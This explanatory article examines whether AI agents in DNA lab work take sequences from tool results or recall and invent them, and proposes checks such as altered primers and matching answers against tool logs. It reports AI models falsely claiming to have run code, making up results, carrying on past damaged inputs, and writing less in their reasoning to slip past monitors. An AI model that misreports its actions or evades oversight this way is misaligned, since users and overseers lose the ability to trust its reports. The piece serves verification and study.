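| Model | Exact copies | Exact copies with CopyGen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% | 74.8% |
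| Qwen3-8B | 67.2% | 90.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 42.8% | 100% |

In one failed copy, a model changed a capital P to a lowercase p in the middle of the string but copied the characters around it correctly. To see why such errors happen, Zhang and colleagues compared the network's score for the correct next token with its highest score for any other token. The correct token usually scored much higher, but errors occurred where the two scores were close. The capital P scored just below the top alternative. A similar error could occur at the letter where two GFP variants differ.

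CopyGen, the researchers' own add-on, leaves the model unchanged. It proposes a stretch of the source text, checks it token by token and slightly adjusts the scores where the margin is narrow. The improvement suggests that small models often have enough information to copy correctly but get a few tokens wrong.

These results are compatible with larger models copying random strings almost perfectly. The models in the table have 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the keys mix uppercase letters, lowercase letters and digits. Neither experiment used DNA.

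As with recall, small error rates add up in long copies. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, a 2026 paper on copying data into program code, found that models often copied short lists correctly but rarely did so beyond a certain length. Training rewards a low average error per token, which doesn't guarantee a perfect long copy. If errors are independent, a 99% chance of copying all 717 letters of GFP correctly requires an error rate below about one in 71,000 letters, or about one in 540,000 for a plasmid of 5,400 letters.

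These figures assume the model copies the sequence once. If a user pastes GFP into the chat and asks for its reverse complement, the model has to copy 717 letters into the tool call and another 717 into the answer. To keep the same 99% chance, it can make at most about one error in 143,000 letters. An error in the first copy is harder to notice, because the program returns a correct reverse complement of the wrong sequence. A harness that passes the letters directly from the user to the tool, and from the tool to the user, avoids both copies.

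### When memory and a tool result disagree

The sequence in a tool result may also conflict with one the model learned in training. For instance, a laboratory's database might return an altered GFP gene to a model that has seen EGFP thousands of times. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) studies conflicts of this kind, mostly with arithmetic. In one example, a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 instead of 127.

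They propose that a model's final answer follows this rule:

p(y|e) ∝ q(y)^(1+a) × exp(φ_e(y))

- y is a possible answer, and e is the evidence, such as a message from a tool.
- q(y) is the probability the model gives to y before it receives the evidence.
- p(y|e) is the probability of y afterwards.
- 1+a is the prior weight, which sets how much the model's earlier preference still counts. At 1 it counts in full, as it would for an ideal reasoner who follows the rules of probability. At 0 it has no effect.
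- φ_e(y) is the tilt, the push that the evidence gives to the answer it proposes. For all other answers it is zero. The unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.
- The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total over all answers makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the model's memory favours a familiar sequence over the tool's sequence by 100 to 1, and the prior weight is 0.4. The odds in favour of the tool's sequence are then

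(1/100)^0.4 × exp(φ) ≈ 0.158 × exp(φ)

The tool's sequence wins when these odds exceed 1, which requires a tilt of more than 0.4 × ln(100), or about 1.84 nats. At full prior weight, it would need more than 4.61 nats. A stronger memory raises the threshold:

| Odds in favour of the remembered sequence | Tilt needed at prior weight 0.4 | Tilt needed at prior weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 0.92 nats | 2.30 nats |
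| 100 to 1 | 1.84 nats | 4.61 nats |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 5.53 nats | 13.82 nats |

In the arithmetic tests, the prior weight of nine models ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 overall. It was lower when the proposed answer came as a tool result, ranging from 0.00 to 0.44. The example's 0.4 is near the top of that second range. The measured tilt was 7 to 36 nats, and even 7 nats would give the tool's sequence odds of about 174 to 1 in the example. If DNA behaved like arithmetic, a memory advantage of 100 to 1 would hardly ever make a model override a tool.

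Memory could have a much larger advantage with DNA, though. If a model were almost certain of a familiar seventeen-letter primer and treated the tool's sequence as random letters, the familiar one would be about 17 billion times as likely from memory. The tool's sequence would then need a tilt of 9.4 nats, which is within the measured range. Nobody appears to have measured the tilt for long DNA sequences in real tool results.

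### Accepting an answer the model had judged wrong

Kawada and Kellis tested twelve open models from four families on eight kinds of problem, in more than ten million trials. In three separate tasks, the model solved each problem alone, judged whether a supplied answer was correct, and solved the problem after a user or tool had supplied an answer.

Models were more likely to accept a wrong tool result if they already tended to give that answer. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer in 65.4% of the arithmetic trials, but accepted comparable wrong answers in only 6.4%.

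But the models also accepted many answers that they had rejected in the judging task. In logic puzzles, they adopted 93% to 100% of the invalid solutions that they had correctly rejected when allowed to write out their reasoning. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when judging, then used all of them when solving the puzzles.

Two of the tasks involved DNA. In the reverse-complement task, a quick check is whether the supplied sequence has the right length and the right number of each letter. An unreversed complement passes this check, so the model has to compare positions to rule it out.

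The other task was to find an open reading frame, a stretch of DNA that begins with a start codon and continues in groups of three bases to a stop codon. A supplied answer can have the right beginning, length and end but still fail a longer check. Llama-3.1-70B adopted 99.4% of the wrong reading frames that it had rejected when asked to judge them.

Reverse complementation was the only one of the five physics and DNA tasks in which correctly rejecting a wrong answer measurably reduced its use. Kawada and Kellis link this to how little work the check takes. The reduction was far from reliable, since Qwen3-8B still adopted 99.2% of the wrong reverse complements it had rejected. Llama-3.3-70B accepted reverse complements less often from a tool than from a user, the opposite of the usual pattern in arithmetic.

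The judging and solving tasks used separate prompts, so a model that adopted a wrong answer hadn't necessarily just checked it. Most models hardly checked at all while solving. In the physics and DNA tasks, ten of the twelve models wrote a median of at most 33 tokens of working, although the limit was 4,096. Gemma-4-31B was an exception. On electrical circuits and reading frames, it accepted 93% of the wrong answers when it had to reply briefly. When it could write out its working, it accepted 45% in the third of trials with the least working and 21% in the third with the most.

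In these tests, models were more likely to trust a tool too much than to ignore it, so the study gives little support to the idea that models generally ignore their tools. However, the tasks were artificial and the researchers wrote the tool messages, so the percentages don't apply directly to working agents. The formula describes which answer a model accepts and doesn't cover mistakes in copying a long sequence letter by letter.

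Too much trust in tools makes remembered inputs harder to catch. If the model types the EGFP sequence from memory when the user meant the natural gene, and a script returns a piece of that sequence, the tool result agrees with what the model already favoured. In the arithmetic tests, models most readily accepted wrong answers that matched their own preference.

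## Why long sessions make it worse

A remembered input or a miscopied letter can make a single answer wrong. Laboratory work usually takes a whole session, in which each result depends on the one before, so one sequence that isn't derived in the sense defined earlier can end up in everything that follows.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move the GFP gene from plasmid P-117 into a new carrier. P-117 carries the natural jellyfish gene. The session has five stages, and each may need ten or more tool calls:

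| Stage | What should happen | How the sequence can lose its link to a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the gene | The database returns the entry for P-117 | The entry has no usable sequence, and the model writes a familiar GFP gene |
| Trim it | A script removes the surrounding letters and leaves the 717 of the gene | The model types the gene into the script from memory |
| Design primers | A script returns a forward and a reverse primer | After several redesigns, the model copies a discarded version |
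| Assemble the plasmid map | A script joins the gene to the carrier | The gene is no longer in the context, so the model types it again |
| Write the report | The model copies the gene and primers from the latest tool results | The context holds only a note that the primers are finished, and the model fills in the letters |

The failures in the first two rows can happen in a short exchange, but they are more likely to occur at some point in a long session. The other three mostly arise because the session is long.

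### How small risks add up

Let q_i be the risk that step i produces an underived sequence. The chance of at least one such sequence in n steps is

1 − (1 − q_1) × (1 − q_2) × ... × (1 − q_n)

Nobody has measured these risks for DNA, so the values here are made up. In the second column of the table, the risk is 1% at every step. In the third, it starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after every 25 steps, as it might if the context became harder to use:

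| Steps | Constant risk of 1% | Rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 22% |
| 50 | 39% | 53% |
| 100 | 63% | 92% |
| 200 | 87% | 99.99% |

If the risk of stating an invented sequence is 1% at each of the first 25 steps and 2% at each of the next 25, the chance of at least one in the session is 1 − 0.99^25 × 0.98^25, or about 53%. A constant risk of 1.5% would give almost the same result, so the chance depends mainly on the average risk per step, which a rising risk increases.

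Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the constant-risk formula around. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of a session without errors falls to s after about

ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. With p = 0.99, an error becomes as likely as not after 69 steps. With p = 0.999, this takes 693 steps. A small improvement per step therefore allows a much longer session.

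The product is exact if each q_i is the risk at step i given that no earlier step produced an underived sequence. If q_i is instead an average over many sessions, the product is correct only if the steps are independent, which they aren't. Suppose that one session in ten has a broken database connection and a 10% risk per step, while the other nine have no risk. The average risk is still 1% per step, but after 50 steps only about 10% of sessions contain an underived sequence, compared with 39% if the steps were independent. The sessions with a broken connection would contain an average of five underived sequences each.

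Data from coding agents show this kind of clustering. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a harness in which a model fixes software bugs. At least one "hallucinated" tool call occurred in 43.9% of the runs. The paper uses that term for calls that refer to something that doesn't exist, such as a missing file or an invalid argument, so it covers bad inputs to tools but not fabricated tool results.

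Of 120,801 calls, 9,595 (7.9%) were hallucinated, and a run had about 27 calls on average. If the errors were independent, roughly 90% of runs of that length would contain at least one, but fewer than half of the runs did. Variation in run length explains part of the gap, but the errors were also concentrated in the affected runs, which had about five hallucinated calls each.

Failed runs averaged 30 calls, and 46.6% of them were affected. Successful runs averaged 16 calls, and 32.3% were affected. This is consistent with the problem accumulating over a session, but runs that hit trouble also take more calls, so length could be a result of the trouble rather than its cause. The way Shan and colleagues chose the runs meant that four in five had failed, so the overall rate of 43.9% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

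Most of these errors also produced an error message, as a call to a missing file does. Even with these messages, in 30.3% of the cases that the researchers traced, the agent never retried the call correctly. It continued for a median of 18 more steps and eventually failed the task. By contrast, a script that receives a misremembered GFP gene returns no error message.

### The right letters among similar ones

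By the time the agent writes its report, the context may hold three versions of the reverse primer that share most of their letters. The current one may be tens of thousands of tokens back, and the letters don't show which version the user approved.

Distance alone seems to be a smaller problem than expected. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, filled the context of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with up to 7,000 made-up facts about drugs, each with an exact number, and asked for single values. The model answered nearly every question correctly, even with the context 97.5% full. It also made no mistakes on 1,000 facts chosen to be easy to confuse, differing only in details such as the name of a gene mutation. An older model, GPT-4o, answered no questions correctly with 3,000 facts.

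This result contradicted Zahn and Chana's prediction that similar facts would interfere with one another. But each fact had a unique label, and each question named exactly one label. In the cloning session, all three primers may have the label "GFP reverse primer". The model then has to connect the right one with a remark such as "use the second version", which might come much later. No published test appears to cover this with DNA.

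The closest evidence from biology is *BioAgent Bench* (2026), in which Fa, Čuljak and colleagues gave agents ten multi-step analyses, many starting from DNA or RNA data. Their robustness tests focused on GPT-5.2. In one test, they added a decoy file that the agent was supposed to ignore, and the agent used it in two of the ten tasks. In one of those tasks, the agent selected every file with a certain ending, which included the genome of the wrong organism. All later tool results were real but came partly from the wrong DNA.

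In another test, the researchers added on-topic but unnecessary text to the prompt. The share of steps completed fell by 28 percentage points on average, but this average is very uncertain because each task ran only once under each condition and the results ranged from a 100-point drop in three tasks to a 75-point gain in one. In the three worst cases, the agent kept restating the task and then stopped. The test shows that extra text can disrupt long tasks, but it gives no evidence that extra text leads to invented DNA letters, since an agent that stops writes no sequence.

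### When a summary keeps the step but drops the letters

Before a session exceeds the maximum context size, many harnesses have a model summarize the history, then replace the history with the summary so the agent can continue, a process called compaction. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) lists Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex among the systems that use it, and notes that even the most recent findings can be heavily compressed. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agents now compact routinely, often well before the context is full.

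Suppose the summary of the cloning session includes the line "GFP reverse primer computed and checked, 24 letters". The line is true, but the letters that the script returned are gone. When the user asks for them, the agent could run the script again. The model could also write the equivalent primer for EGFP, which it has probably seen often in training:

| | |
|---|---|
| **Returned by the script (natural GFP)** | TTATTTGTATAGTTCATCCATGCC |
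| **Familiar alternative (EGFP)** | TTACTTGTACAGCTCGTCCATGCC |

The two primers differ in four letters. Both are 24 letters long and cover the end of the gene, and both versions of that stretch code for the same amino acids, so translating it wouldn't reveal the swap. The summary now makes the error worse, because "computed and checked" seems to apply to letters that no tool returned.

*KVMem* (2026) describes the underlying problem in general terms. Let C(H) be the summary of a history H. Because a summary is shorter than the history, two different histories can have the same one:

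C(H_1) = C(H_2), although H_1 ≠ H_2

P-117 carries natural GFP in one session and EGFP in the other. If both summaries contain only the line about a 24-letter primer, the model has the same context in both sessions, so it gives any particular sequence the same probability in both. The probabilities of the two correct primers can't add up to more than 1, so the chance of a correct answer, averaged over the two sessions, is at most 50%, however good the model is. The agent can do better only by going back to a file or a tool. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the compacted context alone doesn't reveal the error.

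Zahn and Chana measured how many exact values survive summarization. They had Claude condense 2,000 of their drug facts into about 3,000 characters, roughly 1/37 of the original length, then asked it for 20 of the values. The model gave 8 correctly and invented none. For the other 12, it said it didn't have the information.

This is good evidence that a model can admit to a gap after compaction, but it comes from only 20 questions. If the model invented a value 10% of the time, a 20-question test would still find no inventions about one time in eight. The 40% correct figure is also puzzling, because 800 facts would have to fit into 3,000 characters, fewer than four characters each. And the drugs were fictional, so the model had no familiar value to substitute for a missing one, as it does with GFP, whose sequence is well known.

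Another of their experiments is closer to that situation. They put 20 unusual project decisions into a long conversation, such as allowing seven retries where three would be normal. Of these decisions, 91% survived one round of compaction, 62% survived two, and 46% survived three. This time the model didn't report the gaps, and confidently went back to the usual defaults. Replacing a laboratory's own GFP variant with EGFP would be the same kind of mistake. Zahn and Chana propose replacing this kind of memory with an external store for facts, so their choice of tests may favour that store.

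How much compaction harms a task seems to depend on where the results are. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped each run partway, had one of twelve models compress the history to a tenth of its length, and let the original agent finish. The agent then solved 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries from Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve models. These figures somewhat exaggerate the damage, because the agent wouldn't always solve these tasks again even without compaction, and it had no more steps than in the original run.

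In web searches, where the findings existed only in the context, the success rate fell from 52.9% when compaction came early to 34.6% when it came late. In programming, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1% because the agent could still open the files containing its earlier work. A primer saved to a file should likewise survive compaction, but one that appears only in a tool result may be lost.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found much less harm from compaction. The researchers gave agents large projects, such as rebuilding a program or reproducing a research paper, and varied how early compaction started. The timing made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, though the older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one set of tasks when it compacted often. The researchers think such tests suit compaction because the goal stays fixed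 and the work is on disk.

In the 44 real coding sessions they studied, the next summary dropped 6.2% of the user's requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work. "Never state a sequence that you haven't read from a tool result" is an instruction about how to work. If the summary drops this rule along with the primer's sequence, the context contains neither the sequence nor the rule against making one up.

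Some harnesses also save space by deleting old tool results, without writing a summary. In the version that Salle and colleagues tested, the tool's name and arguments stay in the context, and a short notice replaces the output. For the reverse primer, the context would then show that the right script ran on the right gene, but not what it returned. The notice at least marks the gap, which a summary may not do. In their tests, none of which required an exact DNA sequence, this method scored about as well as ordinary summaries.

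### When an earlier error becomes a fact

Once the model has written an EGFP primer into the conversation, that primer is part of the context for every later step and looks the same as one copied from a tool result. When the model writes the report, the earlier statement "The reverse primer is TTACTTG..." is an obvious source to copy from, and each repetition adds another copy to the context.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier errors cause later ones. They gave models a list that paired common words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, made at least one mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs.

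The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with versions that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more often the models got that turn wrong. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, so context length wasn't the problem for them, but errors in the history made them less accurate too.

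This effect increases how many underived sequences follow the first one in a session. It doesn't change the chance that a session contains at least one, because the first always arises in a history without any. The effect would also produce the clusters in the coding data, although a hard task could too.

By contrast, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. That helps when each turn can start afresh, but a model that ignored all its earlier statements couldn't write the cloning session's report, which has to use the earlier primers.

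*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) studied tasks in which a model has to combine information from several turns. Complete instructions were split into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance was 39% lower than when models received the whole instruction at once. When all the pieces came in a single message, models kept about 95% of their performance, so the splitting had lost little information.

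Most of the drop came from inconsistency. The models' best attempts were 16% worse, while the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. They often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own wrong answers. This was also true of the two reasoning models in the study. In the cloning session, a user might first ask for "GFP primers" and mention P-117 only two messages later. By then, the model may already have written primers for EGFP, and it may adjust them when it should start again.

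Repeating the user's information recovered only part of the drop. GPT-4o scored 93.0 with complete instructions, 59.1 with split ones, and 76.6 with split ones that the user restated in full at the end. The models tested are all old now. The drop appeared in conversations with as few as two turns, so the study is evidence about information that arrives in pieces more than about length. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the drop to a mismatch between what the user intends and what the model understands, and reports that its method for closing this gap considerably reduces the drop.

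Compaction can also make a guess look like a fact more directly. In some failed runs in Chen and colleagues' CompAct-Bench study, a summary presented tentative evidence as settled, and the agent then tended to finish too early. For example, the model might write "The gene in P-117 is probably EGFP; check the entry". If the summary shortens this to "P-117 carries EGFP", the agent no longer has a reminder to check the entry.

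An agent may also notice a problem and carry on. Fa and colleagues damaged an input file in each of their ten tasks. The agent noticed the damage in seven tasks but continued the analysis anyway in four of them. It sometimes looked for a workaround, such as downloading other reference data, which can be sensible if the agent reports it. In the cloning session, the agent could replace a damaged P-117 entry with a public GFP record and still name P-117 as the source in its report.

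### Lost reasoning and handovers

A reasoning model may write a caveat in its reasoning but leave it out of its answer. Suppose the database is slow, and the model reasons that it will use the standard GFP gene for now and replace it later, but its reply contains only the gene. Some systems remove the reasoning from earlier turns to save space. In the next turn, the model's context would then contain the gene but no sign that it was a placeholder.

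Nobody appears to have tested this with DNA. In a related test, Salle and colleagues had the harness remove earlier reasoning before the model wrote its summary. GPT-5.4's average score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did no worse. With only three papers and two runs for each, this is weak evidence, but it suggests reasoning sometimes contains information that a later step needs. But Sinha and colleagues think removing old reasoning may be one reason the Qwen3 models didn't repeat earlier mistakes.

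Handovers between agents can have a similar effect. In a large project, a main agent may pass the primer design to a second agent, which works in its own context and returns a short result, as *Slipstream* describes. The main agent receives the two primers but usually not the second agent's tool calls. In many harnesses, the second agent's reply arrives as a tool result, although a model wrote it. If the second agent had recalled the primers from memory, the main agent's context would still show a successful call that returned them.

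The main agent seems unlikely to question such a reply, since models readily accepted wrong tool results in the experiments by Kawada and Kellis. This is an inference, as their tests didn't involve handovers. The second agent could avoid the problem by having a script write the sequence to a file and returning the file's name. The main agent's scripts could then read the file.

### Why a longer session can still be safe

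Newer models can carry out far more steps before they make a mistake. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply while giving the right total at least 80% of the time. The limit was 120 numbers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5, and all three models now have successors. If its errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps, which would give a 200-step session a 2% chance of an error rather than 87%. Adding small numbers is much simpler than designing a plasmid, but the comparison shows that the chance of an error in a long session depends strongly on the error rate per step, which nobody has measured for DNA.

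Repeated compaction doesn't always make the work worse either. In the study by Salle and colleagues, GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions, while GPT-5.3-Codex began to decline after about eight. In the BenchBench-Cloning task described earlier, nearly all the constructs the systems submitted were also built correctly, even though the systems had to carry sequences through several steps. Python let them keep the sequences in variables and files.

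Extra steps can also catch errors. Suppose each step has a 1% risk, and a check finds and corrects nine out of ten underived sequences. The remaining risk is 0.1% per step, which gives these results:

| Steps | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

Asking a model to check its own work is less reliable than comparing its output with a saved copy. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total before each new turn. This helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. A model that rereads its own EGFP primer also has trouble finding errors, because every letter is plausible and the correct version may no longer be in the context. A script that compares the primer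 in the report with the one saved at the design stage would find all four wrong letters, even after 200 steps.

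## Telling from outside whether a sequence was computed

Comparing a report with saved sequences requires access to the agent's files, which many people who use a sequence never have. A colleague who receives a primer by email, for example, has only the letters and perhaps the model's explanation of how it got them.

### What a correct answer is worth

Suppose the email gives ACTGGCCGTCGTTTTAC as the reverse complement of the M13 primer. The colleague can confirm that it contains only valid letters and has the right length, but both are also true of CATTTTGCTGCCGGTCA, which is wrong. The colleague can also work out the reverse complement by hand and find that the answer is correct. How strongly this points to a tool depends on how often the model would have been correct without one:

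odds after = odds before × P(correct | tool) / P(correct | recall)

The odds are those of a tool against recall, and the fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If the tool route always gives a correct answer, and the model recalls this primer correctly 95% of the time, the ratio is 1/0.95, or 1.05 to 1. A correct answer then tells the colleague almost nothing. If recall works only 5% of the time, as it might for an obscure gene, the ratio is 20 to 1. For someone who initially thought the two origins equally likely, the results are:

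| Recall is correct | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a tool was used |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 1.05 | 51% |
| 50% of the time | 2 | 67% |
| 5% of the time | 20 | 95% |

Each additional famous sequence tested adds little evidence. Even if the tests were independent, the colleague would need 59 correct answers, each at a ratio of 1.05, to match one correct answer at 20 to 1.

The model may also have worked out a correct sequence without a tool. If a model gets 97% of short sequences right unaided, as GPT-5 did when writing complements and converting protein codes, a correct short answer is only 1.03 times as likely with a tool as without one. Using the earlier rough extrapolation, that ratio would be about 1.7 for GFP and 60 for a plasmid of 5,400 letters. A correct sequence that is long and unfamiliar is therefore much better evidence of tool use, but the colleague would have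 to run a program to check it.

Wrong answers can be more informative than correct ones. Tool use sometimes produces them too, for instance when the model miscopies the output. If tool use gives a wrong answer 1% of the time and recall does so 5% of the time, an error favours recall by 5 to 1. The kind of error also matters. EGFP codons in an answer that should contain the natural GFP gene suggest that the model remembered the wrong version, either when it wrote the answer or when it typed the input for a script. A missing letter in a run of identical ones is less informative, because it could come from unaided computation or from miscopying a correct tool result.

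### Changing one base of a famous primer

A user who can put questions to the agent can choose one where recall and computation should give different answers. Changing the twelfth letter of the M13 primer from G to T gives a sequence that is unlikely to be common in training text:

| | Primer | Reverse complement |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | GTAAAACGACGGCCAGT | ACTGGCCGTCGTTTTAC |
| **Altered** | GTAAAACGACGTCCAGT | ACTGGACGTCGTTTTAC |

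The user gives the agent the altered primer, without calling it M13, and asks for its reverse complement. This is a proposed test, and nobody appears to have published results from it. Here is how a user might interpret some possible answers:

| Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| ACTGGACGTCGTTTTAC | Correct. A tool returned it, or the model worked it out unaided |
| ACTGGCCGTCGTTTTAC | The model drew on its memory of the familiar primer |
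| CATTTTGCTGCAGGTCA | The model or a faulty script swapped the letters but didn't reverse them |

Memory is a far better explanation for the familiar answer than accident. A model that worked out the sequence unaided and got one letter wrong could write a C in the sixth position by chance, but that is only one of the 51 possible single-letter substitutions in a seventeen-letter sequence.

Even then, the user can't conclude that no tool ran. The model may have changed the primer to the familiar version when copying it into a tool call, and a program may then have correctly computed the reverse complement of the altered primer. The test detects that memory influenced the answer, but not at which step.

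The correct answer rules out simple recall of the familiar sequence, but the model could still have computed it without a tool. A current reasoning model can easily process seventeen letters unaided. A user could make unaided computation harder with a random sequence of several thousand letters, generated by a program that also keeps the correct answer. The altered primer would still be needed, because a random sequence has no familiar version that the model might recall by mistake.

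A test of database access can be more decisive. The user adds an entry containing twenty random DNA letters to the laboratory's database, then asks the agent for that entry's sequence. The chance of guessing it is 4^-20, about 1 in a trillion, and the model cannot recall or calculate the letters because they exist only in the database. If the agent answers correctly, it almost certainly retrieved the entry. This shows that the connection worked for that question, but the agent may still skip the lookup when someone later asks for plain GFP.

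### Asking the model how it got the answer

The obvious next step is to ask the model whether it ran any code. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025), by the non-profit AI research lab Transluce, examines how far such answers can be trusted. OpenAI had given the lab early access to o3, a reasoning model since replaced by newer ones. The model had no tool for running code in the conversations Transluce examined.

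The researchers first questioned o3 by hand. They then had another language model play the user in many more conversations, and used automated analysis to search the transcripts for actions that o3 claimed but could not have taken. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number, and o3 gave one that it said it had generated and tested with a Python program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 attributed the error to a copying mistake. In another, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the results into its answer.

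The laptop is plainly fictional, but the excuse about copying would be hard to dismiss in DNA work, where models do miscopy tool results. If an agent says that its script returned the correct primer but that it dropped a T while writing the reply, it may be right, and the user needs the script's output to check.

Transluce found such claims in other models too, and more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models. Because the researchers were looking for failures, their conversations don't show how often users would have encountered one. They suggested several causes, including the rewards for guessing discussed earlier. A model may also go along with a user who seems to assume it can run code, and a model trained with tools may keep acting as if it has them when it doesn't.

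Another suggested cause is that the system removed o3's reasoning from earlier turns before the next turn began. When the user asked how it had found the prime number, o3 no longer had any record of its working, so it could only produce a plausible account. The same would be true of a model that recalled a primer and was asked about it in the next message. It might describe a script simply because people usually compute reverse complements with scripts.

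Whether this counts as deception depends on what information the model had when it made the claim. In its work on detecting lies, Anthropic treats a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. By this standard, a wrong sequence isn't a lie if the model's best information supports it, but "I ran a script" could be a lie even when the sequence is correct. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) likewise measures honesty separately from accuracy. It found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that many leading models at the time often lied under pressure.

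The online post *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts* describes a small, informal test that illustrates how hard it can be to tell whether a result came from a tool. In 148 experiments with five models, a program compared claims of tool use with the actual tool calls. Qwen3 32B had no tools when it was asked for Apple's current share price, but it gave an exact figure, $193.67. In its written reasoning, it mentioned a tool for share prices, then stated that the tool was available. If that reasoning reflects what the model had concluded, the model was mistaken about its tools, though it still made up the price.

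The post's figures only partly support its conclusion that Qwen3 failed and the Llama models passed. Qwen3 and Llama 4 Scout each falsely claimed to have used tools in 16.7% of trials, which could be as few as one case because each condition had only 6 to 14 trials. Qwen3 did differ in sometimes searching the web after being told not to.

The earlier water-heater transcript looks more like deception, because the model's answer left out a warning that was in its reasoning. The o3 conversations are harder to classify. Claiming to own a laptop goes well beyond an ordinary factual error, but the model might have been unable to give a true account because its reasoning was missing. A biologist doesn't need to know whether a false claim about running a script was a lie or an honest mistake, because both call for the same check.

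Newer models appear to make fewer false claims of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading final reports, including false claims about completed actions and access to tools. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims about four times as often as Astra. In another test, where the task needed a web search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as Astra. These ratios come from artificial tests without OpenAI's usual instructions to the model, so a user can't infer from them how likely a particular claim is to be false.

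### Reading the model's reasoning

Some systems let the user or developer read what a reasoning model writes before its answer. For a primer, that text might show seventeen letters numbered and swapped one by one, which would be good evidence that the model computed the sequence without a tool. If the text is blank or very short, it is harder to interpret, because the model may have recalled the answer or worked it out inside the network.

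Written reasoning can also leave out what determined the answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic added hints to questions. When their answers depended on the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so detail isn't evidence that an explanation is complete. Both models are now old, and the hints weren't DNA sequences, but the earlier addition example suggests that a model could also write out a detailed derivation for a primer it had recalled.

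OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor in this way. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. In one test, just telling Astra that a program was monitoring its reasoning could make it write much less, and it occasionally escaped detection as a result.

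The system card also reports that when OpenAI prevented the models from writing any reasoning, Astra could complete a much wider range of tasks than earlier models, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. The UK's AI Security Institute found signs that the tasks a model can do this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long a person would need. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer a setting that turns reasoning off completely. But if the ability extends to DNA, Astra might work out a longer reverse complement than earlier models could without showing any steps.

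Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra's reasoning isn't expressed in natural language. The Information, a technology publication, had first reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design in which the text passes through some of the network's layers repeatedly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the reporting had caused undue alarm. In the system card, OpenAI was quite confident that Astra's greater control over its reasoning isn't specifically due to changes in the model's architecture, but it was still investigating the cause.

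The most worrying results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide a necessary chain of reasoning inside unrelated text, and in its other tests Astra broke fewer safety and security restrictions than Sol. These results don't suggest that Astra tries to hide where a primer came from, but they do mean that a user shouldn't treat the absence of a mention of recall as evidence that a tool was used.

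OpenAI's monitoring tests separate a model's written reasoning from its actions. Monitors that read only actions often recognise highly destructive behaviour, but they have trouble telling subtle sabotage from an honest mistake, because the difference depends on intent. Checking whether a primer was computed is easier, because the harness can record whether a script ran on it.

### Matching an answer to the tool log

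Suppose the colleague now receives the harness's log as well as the reply. The relevant entries are:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent requests "M13 forward (-20)" from primers.txt |
| 2 | The file tool returns GTAAAACGACGGCCAGT |
| 3 | The agent calls the reverse-complement tool with GTAAAACGACGGCCAGT |
| 4 | The tool returns ACTGGCCGTCGTTTTAC |
| 5 | The agent's answer gives ACTGGCCGTCGTTTTAC |

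A person or a program can check the sequence like this:

1. Extract the letters from the answer. Remove spaces, line breaks and position numbers, and convert everything to capitals.
2. Search for the complete sequence in the tool results that came before the answer. Ignore tool calls, because the model wrote those. Here the match is in entry 4.
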